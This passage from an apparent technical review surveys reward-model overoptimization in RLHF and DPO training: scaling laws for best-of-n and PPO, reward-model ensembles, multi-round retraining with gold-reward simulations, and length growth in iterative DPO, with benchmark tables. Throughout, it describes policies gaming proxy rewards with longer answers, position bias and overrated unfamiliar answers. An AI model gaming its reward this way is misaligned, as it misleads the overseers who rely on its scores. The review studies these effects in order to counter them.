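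They optimized against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy's weights never change: it writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the weights in many small steps, and they ran it almost always without a KL penalty. They then compared the gold reward with d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. On a scale where the initial policy's mean reward is zero, two formulas fit the results:

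best-of-n: R = d · ( a − b·d )

reinforcement learning: R = d · ( a − b·log d )

Gao and colleagues call the fitted constants α and β, but this report uses a and b because β already stands for the penalty weight. Roughly, a reflects how much the optimization helps, and b reflects how strongly exploitation bends the curve back down. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and confirmed that it held up to n = 60,000.

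Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is b·exp(a/b − 1).

With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, best-of-n peaks at d = 1.25, or 1.56 nats, which corresponds to about n = 12. The gain at that peak is 0.63 standard deviations of gold reward, and it falls to zero by about n = 1,400. If b is 0.2 instead, the peak gain doubles and occurs at about n = 1,400. The reinforcement learning peak is even more sensitive to b. With a = 1, lowering b from 1/2 to 1/3 moves that peak from 7.4 nats to 55.

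Random errors in the proxy can't explain why gold reward falls. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. An answer that scores x above average on the proxy then has a true reward that is, on average,

x · Var(true) / ( Var(true) + Var(noise) )

above average. This is less than the proxy score promised, but it still rises with x. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and then apply this to answers that are already too long. Answer C in the three-answer example, rare at first and overrated by the reward model, is an exploit of this kind.

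One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The answer that a small proxy reward model scored highest out of 10 was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The highest-scoring answer out of 100 was a confused one about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model itself overrated at 0.55, above the sponge.

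### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had a lower *b*, so their policies reached a higher peak and could move further before quality fell. In reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fit reward models of every size. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it performed better to begin with, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

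More preference data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing, which gives a validation loss of 0.693. Training longer on the same comparisons didn't make up for having too few. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686 and four passes brought it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 brought it to 0.655.

Runs with different KL penalty coefficients (β) had about the same gold reward at the same KL, so the penalty acted like early stopping. But it raised the proxy reward at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

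These experiments used models that are now several generations old, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) re-examined the effect of data more recently in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies built on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward reached at any n up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the peak gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

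For the smallest proxy, a formula with plain log M fit almost as well. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also covered more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the benefit of more data may therefore have come from the greater variety of prompts.

Aouad and colleagues also prove a limit on the gain that any method can get from M comparisons within a KL budget of K nats:

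gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the standard deviation of gold reward and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Optimizing beyond about log(pM) nats brings no further gain, so the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the data. The theorem explains why gold reward stops rising, but not why it falls. To show that a policy can come close to the limit, the proof uses an ideal proxy equal to the expected gold reward given the data, and optimizing that proxy harder never lowers the expected gold reward. Real reward models, unlike this ideal proxy, are overconfident about unfamiliar answers.

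### DPO can peak within one epoch

DPO on a fixed dataset is the cleanest test of a single training round, because best-of-n never trains the policy and PPO keeps sampling new answers as it trains. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) studied direct alignment algorithms, the family of methods that includes DPO, by training open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. For each size they tried seven values of β and three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC, which stops pushing two answers apart once the gap between them is large enough. Each run made one pass over the data. A GPT-4 model then compared the policy's summaries with the human-written ones in the dataset.

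As β fell and the policies moved further from the reference, win rates rose and then declined under all three losses. Many runs with a weak penalty peaked after only a quarter of the epoch. That is about 180 gradient steps at 128 pairs per step, and the first 150 were a warm-up with a reduced learning rate. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its reference and started to decline almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was more robust, and with IPO it showed little or no decline.

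Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fit these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the shape of their best-of-n formula, fit about equally well, so these fits don't show which of the two formulas is better. Each win rate came from 256 prompts and has a standard error of about three points, so the same rise and fall across many settings is better evidence than any single drop.

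DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so the decline needs another explanation. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the loss compares only the two answers in each pair, so it barely constrains the probabilities of answers outside the dataset. Many policies with equally good losses assign those answers different probabilities. In a toy experiment, they trained a small network on a single preference between two paths through a tree. All three losses moved substantial probability onto paths absent from the data.

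A developer can't rely on the training metrics to notice this. Among models of the same size, the win rate was almost unrelated to how accurately the policy's implicit reward, β·log(π/π_ref), ranked held-out pairs.

### Length growth in one DPO run

A single DPO run can also make answers much longer than the data would suggest. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue preferences and on the Reddit summaries. The preferred answers were on average about 5% longer than the rejected ones in the dialogues and 8% longer in the summaries. The trained models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller β made them even longer.

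In a dialogue run with β = 0.1, answers became almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first 10% of the first epoch. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at that point. Over the rest of the two epochs, length and KL kept rising but the win rate didn't. GPT-4 is biased toward long answers, so real quality may have peaked even earlier.

Park and colleagues trace the growth to answers outside the training distribution. Length explained 30–46% of the variation in implicit reward on the policy's own answers, but little or none on answers from the dataset. Part of this correlation would appear even if the training had no length bias. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and each token in text the policy wrote adds a positive amount on average, so longer answers get more reward.

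In a more convincing experiment, they added a length term to the DPO loss so that the policy learns less from a pair when the preferred answer is the longer one. Length then grew little, and the win rate improved steadily for two epochs. The final model beat the standard DPO model with answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL. At least in this run, the policy's early shift to longer answers seems to have limited other improvements.

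Length doesn't fully explain this. When Rafailov and colleagues applied the same correction to the summaries, the win rate still rose and then fell, perhaps more sharply than without it.

### Ensembles of reward models

If a policy exploits errors specific to one reward model, a group of reward models should be harder to exploit. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using open models in a close copy of Gao and colleagues' setup. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion and most of the proxies 44 million. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

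One study trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, gold reward did not fall with the minimum or the disagreement penalty. It did fall with the plain mean when the labels were noisy, because one proxy's large overestimate can raise the average. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

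Under PPO, Coste and colleagues found that taking the minimum reward across the ensemble or penalizing disagreement among its models reduced the fall in gold reward, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). With noisy labels, a single reward model needed β = 0.2 to avoid the fall, and a penalty that large also removed much of the gain in gold reward. This is expected if the KL penalty acts as early stopping, as Gao and colleagues describe it.

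An ensemble helps only where its members disagree. These five started from the same pretrained model and used the same training data, so any bias in the labels, such as a preference for long answers, would probably appear in all of them.

### The same pattern in current online training

The rise and fall still occurs with newer models and algorithms. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a variant of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Their frozen reward model compares answers along three learned axes instead of giving each a single score. If the differences between answers start to concentrate on one axis, an optional controller gives that axis less weight and raises β.

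The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval after each of five passes over the prompts. The starting model's published score is about 22.6%.

| Reward model | Controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | Off | 45.39 | 48.62 | 47.13 | 43.85 | 39.27 |
| 2 billion parameters | On | 45.62 | 48.93 | 51.08 | 50.81 | 50.18 |
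| 8 billion parameters | Off | 49.74 | 55.92 | 52.84 | 51.46 | 47.82 |
| 8 billion parameters | On | 49.83 | 53.96 | 56.51 | 56.84 | 56.47 |

Without the controller, both runs peaked after two epochs and then lost eight or nine points. The smaller reward model produced a lower peak, as in the 2022 experiments. Standard GRPO with an ordinary single-score reward model also peaked before the third epoch and then declined. Longer answers explain little of the declines, since average length in the uncontrolled run with the larger reward model grew by only about 1% between the first and third epochs, while the measure of concentration on one axis rose from 0.02 to 0.11.

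The controller prevented most of the decline, but with the larger reward model, stopping early would have worked nearly as well. The uncontrolled run scored 55.92% after two epochs, compared with a best of 56.84% with the controller. An AI judge gave these scores, so they show a decline on only one held-out measure.

These runs are a less clean single-round baseline than DPO on a fixed dataset, because the policy generates new answers at every step. Still, Umer and colleagues never retrained the reward model or started a new round from a reset reference. If the table's columns were labeled rounds instead of epochs, they would look just like evidence that repeated rounds cause exploitation.

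### What a multi-round study has to beat

The single-round curve already predicts a decline from round to round. If the earlier best-of-4 example, with its frozen reward model and perfect copying, runs for five rounds instead of three, the successive policies are equivalent to the best of 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 answers from the original model. On the best-of-n curve with a = 1 and b = 0.4, their gold rewards are 0.54, 0.62, 0.51, 0.31 and 0.06. Quality peaks in round two and falls almost to the original model's level by round five, but a single selection from 1,024 of the original model's answers would produce the same final gold reward.

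To attribute exploitation to repeated rounds, a study has to show that its multi-round policy falls below the single-round curve. Plotting that curve requires more than one run at the default settings. It takes several single-round runs of increasing optimization strength, all from the same starting model and against the same reward model.

Comparing a multi-round run with a single-round control also requires a common measure of optimization pressure. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so equal KL is a fair basis for comparison only if both runs use the same algorithm. With a frozen reward model, researchers can also compare gold rewards at equal proxy reward, which made reinforcement learning and best-of-n look much more alike. That comparison fails if the developers retrain the reward model between rounds. The single-round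 control should then get as many preference labels as the multi-round run gets in total, because extra labels alone raise the peak gold reward.

Finally, the evaluations have to include checkpoints within each round, because a weakly penalized DPO run can pass its best point in the first quarter of an epoch. If each round lasts a full epoch, quality may already be falling when round one ends. Researchers who test only the final models could then mistake a continuation of that decline in round two for an effect of repetition.

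## Multi-round simulations with a known gold reward

Later rounds don't necessarily exploit the reward model more than the first. In a four-round simulation, Wolf and colleagues collected new labels and retrained the reward model every round. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round with their best settings, but with their worst, the policy collapsed early and never recovered.

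### Four rounds with new labels

Wolf and colleagues used a Pythia model with 410 million parameters as the policy, after fine-tuning it to follow instructions. The proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the gold model had 7 billion. In each round, the latest policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labeled the better one. They trained a new proxy on these labels, always starting from the same checkpoint, and then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy on 2,000 unseen prompts. They ran most settings with eight random seeds.

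Optimization in these rounds was very strong because the penalty barely constrained the policy. With β at 0.0001, a policy 200 nats away from the reference loses only 0.02 points of reward to the penalty. Answers could have at most 256 tokens, so a policy at 200 nats had shifted by at least 0.78 nats per token on average. In round one, gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below zero.

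The most successful setup restarted the policy from its original weights every round and trained the proxy on the labels from all rounds so far. Gold reward at a given KL improved each round, and the proxy's average score moved closer to the gold average. The gains became small after about three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

With restarts, optimization pressure on the policy doesn't accumulate. The policy in round four took the same 6,000 steps from the same weights as the policy in round one, and only the reward model differed. The improvement therefore has to come from the labels, either because there were more of them or because they covered more useful answers.

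### More labels or better-placed labels

The pooled dataset grew from 1,000 comparisons in round one to 4,000 by round four. The larger dataset alone could explain much of the improvement, because 1,000 comparisons may be too few to train a useful reward model, as they were for Gao and colleagues. Wolf and colleagues didn't report a first round with 4,000 labels on the original model's answers, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from dataset size.

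Two of their other settings come close to an answer because they kept the reward model's training set at 1,000 comparisons, using either only the newest labels or a sample from every round. Both restarted the policy from the same weights each round and ran the same number of PPO steps, so only the labeled answers differed from round one. Both did worse than pooling, mainly between 50 and 200 nats, but much better than round one, with gold reward staying positive at distances where the first policy had collapsed. Labels on an optimized policy's answers thus seem to be more useful than labels on the original model's answers, and collecting them takes more than one round.

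In the three-answer example, too, retraining removed the exploit once the policy produced it often enough for it to be labeled. Retraining mostly worked in these simulations without Gauthier and colleagues' correction, although their parameter-steering argument implies that ordinary training will tend to keep retraining from removing exploits.

The evidence for collapse and recovery at high KL is weaker than it would appear from the number of runs. The setting that used only the newest labels had four seeds instead of eight. Wolf and colleagues also grouped the checkpoints from all seeds by KL before averaging them, so the averages at the highest KL values may depend on the few runs that drifted furthest. A variant of the sampling method that used each prompt only once did slightly better at KL values between 100 and 250 nats.

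A developer could also keep the old reward models instead of the old labels, and combine their scores or weights. With 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores or the weights was no better overall than using the newest proxy alone. This is plausible for an average of scores, because the first proxy was never trained on the exploits and still scores them highly. Taking the minimum score is stricter, since an answer needs a high score from every proxy. With 160-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores and taking the minimum improved the most, and by round four both came close to the results from pooled labels. But both require running every old reward model during training, whereas pooling only lengthens the reward model's own training.

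It isn't clear that further rounds would close the remaining gap. Wolf and colleagues compare the process to performative prediction, a branch of statistics about models whose predictions change the data they are later applied to. In that theory, a reward model is stable if retraining it after the policy has optimized against it produces the same reward model. Repeated retraining is guaranteed to converge to a stable reward model only if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. PPO can violate this condition because a slight change in reward can produce a very different policy. Even a stable reward model may be accurate only on the answers the policy produces, as in the linear example from Gauthier and colleagues.

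### Restarting or continuing

The choice of starting weights made the difference between steady improvement and lasting failure. Wolf and colleagues' options all follow from one formula:

start_k = (1 − η) · start_{k−1} + η · result_{k−1}

Here start_{k−1} and result_{k−1} are the policy's weights at the beginning and end of the previous round. The policy continues if η = 1 and restarts if η = 0, and values in between give the interpolated start.

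The cleanest comparison holds the preference data fixed by sampling from all rounds. With restarts, the policy improved every round. With continued weights, it overoptimized again in round two, and its mean gold reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. With interpolation, the policy improved steadily on average but didn't catch up with restarts, and the seeds that had collapsed most severely didn't recover. Interpolation worked better with the larger proxies, and Wolf and colleagues suspect it could match or overtake restarting with more rounds.

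The continued policies did not recover, even though each new proxy had trained on labels for those policies' bad answers. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, because once a policy produces little except minor variations on one exploit, a better reward model has few good answers to reward.

Harmful compounding could explain this result, but so could the difference in total training. By the end of round four, a continued policy has taken 24,000 PPO steps and a restarted one only 6,000. Separating the two explanations would require a single round of 24,000 steps, or four continued rounds of 1,500 steps each. Round one was also strong enough to damage the policy before any continuation began. The result is good evidence that developers can't easily train a policy out of a collapse, but much weaker evidence about continuing from a policy that is still healthy. Wolf and colleagues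 stress early stopping for anyone who doesn't restart.

Runs with continued or interpolated weights also reset the reference policy to the new starting point. This reset can hardly have mattered at such a small β, but it might with an ordinary penalty.

### Errors that averages hide

The usual test for exploitation compares the mean proxy reward with the mean gold reward. The two means can match even when the proxy badly overrates a few answers, and further optimization will favor those answers. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the whole score distributions, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

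They first rescaled the proxy scores r and the gold scores g to have mean zero and variance one, so that differences in units didn't count. They then estimated

MMD² = E[ k(r, r′) ] + E[ k(g, g′) ] − 2 · E[ k(r, g) ]

where r′ and g′ are second, independent draws. The function k(a, b) = exp( −(a − b)² / (2s²) ) is near one when two scores are close and near zero when they are far apart, and the width s sets what counts as close. If the two distributions are the same, the three terms cancel. If one has a tail that the other lacks, scores from different models are less alike than scores from the same model, and the result is positive.

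Suppose a policy writes nine ordinary answers and one exploit. The proxy gives −1 to each ordinary answer and 9 to the exploit, while the gold model gives 1 to each ordinary answer and −9 to the exploit. Both averages are zero, so comparing them reveals no problem. After rescaling, with s = 1, the squared MMD is 0.33.

With pooled labels and restarts, the MMD fell at first as the policy moved toward the kinds of answers the labels covered. It rose again at high KL in all four rounds, fastest in round one. The proxy therefore still had errors that the narrowing gap between averages didn't fully reflect.

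A low MMD is weaker evidence than a high one, because the statistic ignores which score belongs to which answer. If the scores are spread symmetrically, a proxy that ranks all the answers in reverse order gets an MMD of zero. A low MMD also didn't mean the most gold reward in the simulations. Training the proxy on only the newest labels gave a consistently low MMD in the final round, but pooling labels across rounds produced more gold reward.

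### Online training as thousands of tiny rounds

Online DPO is at the other extreme, with one round per gradient step. If repetition itself caused exploitation, thousands of tiny rounds should do worse than one pass over fixed data.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested online and offline training with a gold model. They used the IPO loss, which they expect to behave much like DPO. They relabeled four public preference datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations, with an 11-billion-parameter gold model. The online runs trained a 770-million-parameter policy for 4,000 steps, with each step using 32 new pairs labeled by a frozen proxy of the same size. The offline runs trained directly on the gold model's labels for the original pairs. Both used the starting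 model as the reference.

Gold win rate rose and then fell as KL increased, on all four datasets and under both methods. Tang and colleagues don't give a single KL at which the fall begins. In the scaling runs, policies with 770 million and 3 billion parameters peaked at similar KL values, though each is measured from a different starting model. Online training generally had a higher win rate than offline training at a given KL, and its peak was higher on every dataset, clearly for summaries and helpfulness and less clearly for the other two. Exploitation therefore occurred both in online training, which ran for thousands of rounds against a frozen proxy, and in offline training on a single dataset.

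The frozen proxy became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the proxy's training data. Tang and colleagues measured this by comparing the proxy's preferences on newly generated pairs with the gold model's. They also found that the proxy, which took two answers as input in order, slightly favored one position regardless of writing quality, and that online training easily exploited this bias. They fixed it by scoring each pair in both orders and using the difference.

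Another of their experiments isolates the effect of data order. They saved every labeled pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs, and trained a fresh copy of the starting model on them. On most datasets, this performed little better than training on the original offline data, though Chatbot Arena was probably an exception. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. With the IPO loss, then, most of the benefit of online training came from a helpful effect of chaining, which is that the policy trains on each pair while it is still close to the one that generated it.

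When Tang and colleagues replaced the IPO loss with training the model to imitate the better answer in each pair, the shuffled data gave roughly the same results as online training. That procedure is close to multi-round rejection sampling with two answers per prompt, so the order of the data may matter much less for rejection sampling than for DPO and similar methods.

They also collected pairs in which the final online policy had written both answers, had the gold model label them, and trained the starting model on these pairs. It barely improved, although the answers were much better than its own. This is probably because the starting model seldom writes such answers, and learning which of two unfamiliar answers is better taught it little about its usual ones. Pairs with at least one answer from the starting model worked better. This complicates the advice to restart. In the simulations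 by Wolf and colleagues, restarting worked even with only the newest labels, because the labels trained a reward model that then scored the restarted policy's own answers. A developer who restarts iterative DPO and trains directly on pairs from the latest policy skips this step and may get little from the data.

Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, varied the size of the rounds. They mainly wanted to speed up training by letting the policy learn from slightly old answers while the next ones were being generated. They trained 410-million-parameter Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts against a frozen proxy reward model of the same size, with a 6.7-billion-parameter model as the gold reward. Every run made 256 updates on batches of 512 examples. In each round, the policy generated N batches and trained on all of them before generating more, with N between 1 and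 64. The number of rounds therefore ranged from 256 (N = 1) to four (N = 64).

With PPO, all of these runs followed roughly the same curve of gold win rate against distance from the starting model. Runs with larger, and therefore fewer, rounds moved along the curve more slowly, so after 256 updates they had traveled less far and had a lower win rate. This is expected under the accumulated-pressure account when the reward model is frozen and the reference is fixed.

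The strength of each update did shift the curve. In some online DPO runs, Noukhovitch and colleagues made two or three updates on each batch instead of one. In others, they sampled four answers per prompt and trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. This roughly doubled the reward gap within each pair and let them halve the number of updates. Both changes made training more efficient in some respect, but the policy had to drift further to reach the same gold win rate.

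They measure distance by the starting model's perplexity on the policy's summaries, which reflects how unlikely those summaries are under the starting model. KL also depends on how varied the summaries are. If a policy narrows to a few summaries that the starting model already gave high probability, its KL from the starting model can grow large while the perplexity falls. The shared curve might therefore split into separate curves under a better measure.

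Noukhovitch and colleagues report no late decline in gold win rate. Tang and colleagues trained on about the same number of examples but made 16 times as many updates, at a higher learning rate, which may simply have pushed the policy further.

The best size for a round probably depends on the loss. In the runs by Noukhovitch and colleagues, PPO did best with new answers for every update. Online DPO was much less harmed by older answers and was the only method that still learned reasonably well with 64 batches per round. *Humanline* (2025) avoids sampling at every step in online DPO, partly because sampling that often leads to worse results. It uses larger rounds and resets the reference model to the latest checkpoint at the start of each one.

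*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) used larger rounds of DPO and also found that gold reward at a given KL improved from one round to the next. Its first round beat DPO trained on a fixed dataset, despite using less of that data. But each plotted curve ends at the highest gold reward of its round, so the plots would not show a decline later in a round.

### Mathematics as the held-out truth

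In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) updated both the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, and the reward model over three rounds. They measured accuracy on mathematics problems instead of a gold reward. The reward model scored each step of a solution, and the lowest step score was the solution's overall score. In each round, DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, marked the steps in the policy's latest solutions. Tu and colleagues updated the reward model on those marks, then ran DPO on pairs of high- and low-scoring solutions.

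The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Test | Base model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.4 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 91.5 |
| MATH-500 | 64.2 | 71.8 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Gaokao 2023 | 55.6 | 61.6 | 63.4 | 62.6 |
| Minerva-Math | 20.6 | 26.5 | 28.7 | 34.2 |
| Average | 56.7 | 62.7 | 64.0 | 65.8 |

Average accuracy rose in every round, so there is no sign that exploitation outweighed real improvement. Two-thirds of the total gain came in round one. Minerva-Math accounted for three-quarters of the gain in round three, while the Gaokao score fell by 0.8 points, which is too little to mean much in a single run.

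The reward model also became better at finding mistakes in solutions from an outside benchmark. When Tu and colleagues used it to choose among 64 solutions from the latest policy, the updated version did better than the previous round's version. This fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that labels on recent answers are especially useful, although the gain was less than two percentage points.

Tu and colleagues don't compare these rounds with three rounds against a frozen reward model, so their results can't show that the updates prevented exploitation. A single round could also do nearly as well. To stop the policy from exploiting the reward model, they ran one round in which the rejected solution in each pair had a high reward-model score but the wrong final answer. The policy then averaged 64.0%, the same as after two rounds of the joint procedure.

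### Conditions that favor retraining

The models in the gold-reward simulations are tiny by current standards, and it is hard to say how this biases the results. Small reward models are easy to exploit, so the collapse in round one may be worse than a developer with a large reward model would see. However, small policies may be worse at finding subtle exploits. Wolf and colleagues chose a small policy partly because policy size hardly affected the shape of the curve in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but those covered only single rounds.

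A learned gold model probably makes retraining look more effective than it would be with people. Coste and colleagues explain that researchers make the gold model much larger than the proxy to imitate human preferences that are too complex for any reward model to capture fully. But a 7-billion-parameter gold model is still a neural network trained on text, and another such network may learn to imitate it more easily than it could learn people's judgments. Because the same gold model supplies the labels and the final scores, each round of retraining also moves the proxy directly toward the model used to evaluate it, even if that round carries forward or amplifies a bias in the labels.

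The labels are also better than most projects can get. The gold model's labels are consistent and unaffected by fatigue, and they are available immediately for the latest policy's answers. As a rough rule, flipping a quarter of the labels, as Coste and colleagues did in some single-round runs, halves the average signal in each label, so a developer needs at least four times as many labels to get the same information. Wolf and colleagues added no such errors, so their simulations don't show whether 1,000 noisy human comparisons per round would repair a reward model as well as 1,000 clean ones did.

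## Growth in response length across rounds

Answers got longer in most published runs of multi-round preference training. In the most extreme case, a 7-billion-parameter model went from about 1,400 characters per answer to about 5,600 in three rounds. Some prompts need a longer answer, so growth in length counts as exploitation only if the extra text doesn't make the answers better.

### The published runs

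*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang et al., 2024) describes training Llama 2 70B on its own grades. The first of its three iterations is supervised fine-tuning, so only two are rounds of DPO. The company Snorkel AI ran three rounds of DPO on Mistral 7B, using labels from PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters. Many later projects copied this recipe.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, repeated that recipe separately with DPO, IPO and their own loss, SPPO. While DPO constrains only the gap between two answers, SPPO gives each answer its own target, which should make an answer more probable if its estimated win rate is above one half and less probable if it is below. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, modified this loss and measured the earlier models on more benchmarks.

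*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used a much larger judge, the reward model Starling-RM-34B. *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) went back to PairRM but changed the DPO loss. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the policy's own implicit reward as the judge, a method called DICE. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the policy graded its own answers and also learned to grade better. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) describes iterative DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model with a learned reward model.

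The table gives average characters per answer on AlpacaEval and win rates in percent. Each series begins with the starting model unless otherwise noted in the cell, and a dash marks a missing figure. MT-Bench is a set of 80 multi-turn questions, and GPT-4 scores the answers out of 10.

| Run | Judge | Length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Other scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, Llama 2 70B | The policy | 1,092 → 1,552 → 2,552 | 9.9 → 15.4 → 20.4 | — | MT-Bench 6.78 → 7.01 → 7.25 |
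| Snorkel, Mistral 7B, three rounds | PairRM | 1,676 → 2,736 | 14.7 → 30.2 | 17.1 → 26.4 | Arena-Hard 12.6 → 20.7 |
| Wu and colleagues, DPO, Mistral 7B | PairRM | 1,676 → 1,723 → 2,028 → 2,189 | 14.7 → 20.4 → 24.5 → 23.4 | 17.1 → 23.8 → 24.2 → 22.3 | MT-Bench 7.51 → 7.02 → 7.06 → 7.09 |
| Wu and colleagues, IPO, Mistral 7B | PairRM | 1,676 → 1,693 → 2,660 → 2,760 | 14.7 → 20.8 → 23.4 → 22.5 | 17.1 → 23.8 → 21.1 → 20.1 | — |
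| Wu and colleagues, SPPO, Mistral 7B | PairRM | 1,676 → 1,855 → 2,019 → 2,163 | 14.7 → 23.5 → 27.6 → 31.0 | 17.1 → 24.8 → 26.9 → 28.5 | Arena-Hard 12.6 → 18.7 → 20.4 → 23.3 |
| Wu and colleagues, SPPO, Llama 3 8B | PairRM | 1,899 → 1,962 → 2,021 → 2,066 | 22.6 → 31.7 → 36.0 → 39.9 | 22.9 → 31.7 → 35.2 → 38.8 | Arena-Hard, rounds 1 to 3: 31.0, 30.1, 29.8 |
| Chen, Zhu and colleagues, S-SPPO, Llama 3 8B | PairRM | 1,899 → 2,114 → 2,208 → 2,287 | 22.6 → 34.7 → 42.1 → 46.5 | 22.9 → 31.3 → 37.1 → 41.0 | Arena-Hard, rounds 1 to 3: 30.0, 30.6, 31.5 |
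| Liu and colleagues, plain DPO, OpenChat 7B, three rounds | Starling-RM-34B | 1,376 → about 5,600 | 12.4 → 57.6 | 17.7 → 45.5 | Arena-Hard 13.0 → 18.1 |
| Liu and colleagues, length penalty, OpenChat 7B | Starling-RM-34B | 1,376 → 2,058 → 1,938 → 2,045 | 12.4 → 30.5 → 41.7 → 50.3 | 17.7 → 29.4 → 42.1 → 50.5 | Arena-Hard 13.0 → 20.7 (round 3) |
| Shen and colleagues, AIPO, Mistral 7B, best round | PairRM | 1,676 → 2,423 | 14.7 → 37.8 | 17.1 → 29.6 | Arena-Hard 12.6 → 22.2 |
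| Chen, Liu and colleagues, DICE, Zephyr 7B | The policy's implicit reward | 1,848 after round 1 | 10.7 → 17.7 → 20.2 → 15.3 | 12.7 → 19.0 → 20.7 → 14.0 | Arena-Hard 10.2 → 18.2 → 18.5 |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Llama 3 8B | The policy | 1,943 → 1,949 → 2,001 → 2,064 → 2,003 | 25.1 → 27.6 → 33.3 → 37.2 → 39.5 | 25.5 → 27.9 → 32.7 → 35.5 → 39.4 | Arena-Hard 24.2 → 25.1 → 27.4 → 27.6 → 29.1 |
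| *RLHF Workflow*, 8B | Learned reward model | Well above the supervised baseline | — | Higher with a length penalty | Chat-Arena-Hard lower with a length penalty |

The IPO run is the clearest case of length exploitation. In round two, its answers grew by almost 1,000 characters, and its raw win rate rose by 2.6 points while its length-controlled win rate fell by 2.7. In round three of the DPO run, answers grew again, but both the raw and length-controlled win rates fell.

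Length alone doesn't determine the result, however. After three rounds, the DPO and SPPO versions of Mistral wrote answers of nearly the same length (2,189 and 2,163 characters), but SPPO's length-controlled win rate was six points higher. Implementation also affects the result. *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) also reports that answers grew longer in every iterative DPO baseline, but its own baseline finished with a length-controlled win rate of 29.95%. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, which pooled the data from all previous rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose throughout three rounds.

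Some of the reported declines are too small to interpret. Chen, Zhu and colleagues describe a drop in SPPO's Arena-Hard score with Llama 3, from 31.0 to 29.8, as a severe collapse. But Arena-Hard scores have a margin of error of about two points either way, and Shen and colleagues report a score of 34.0 for what appears to be the same final model.

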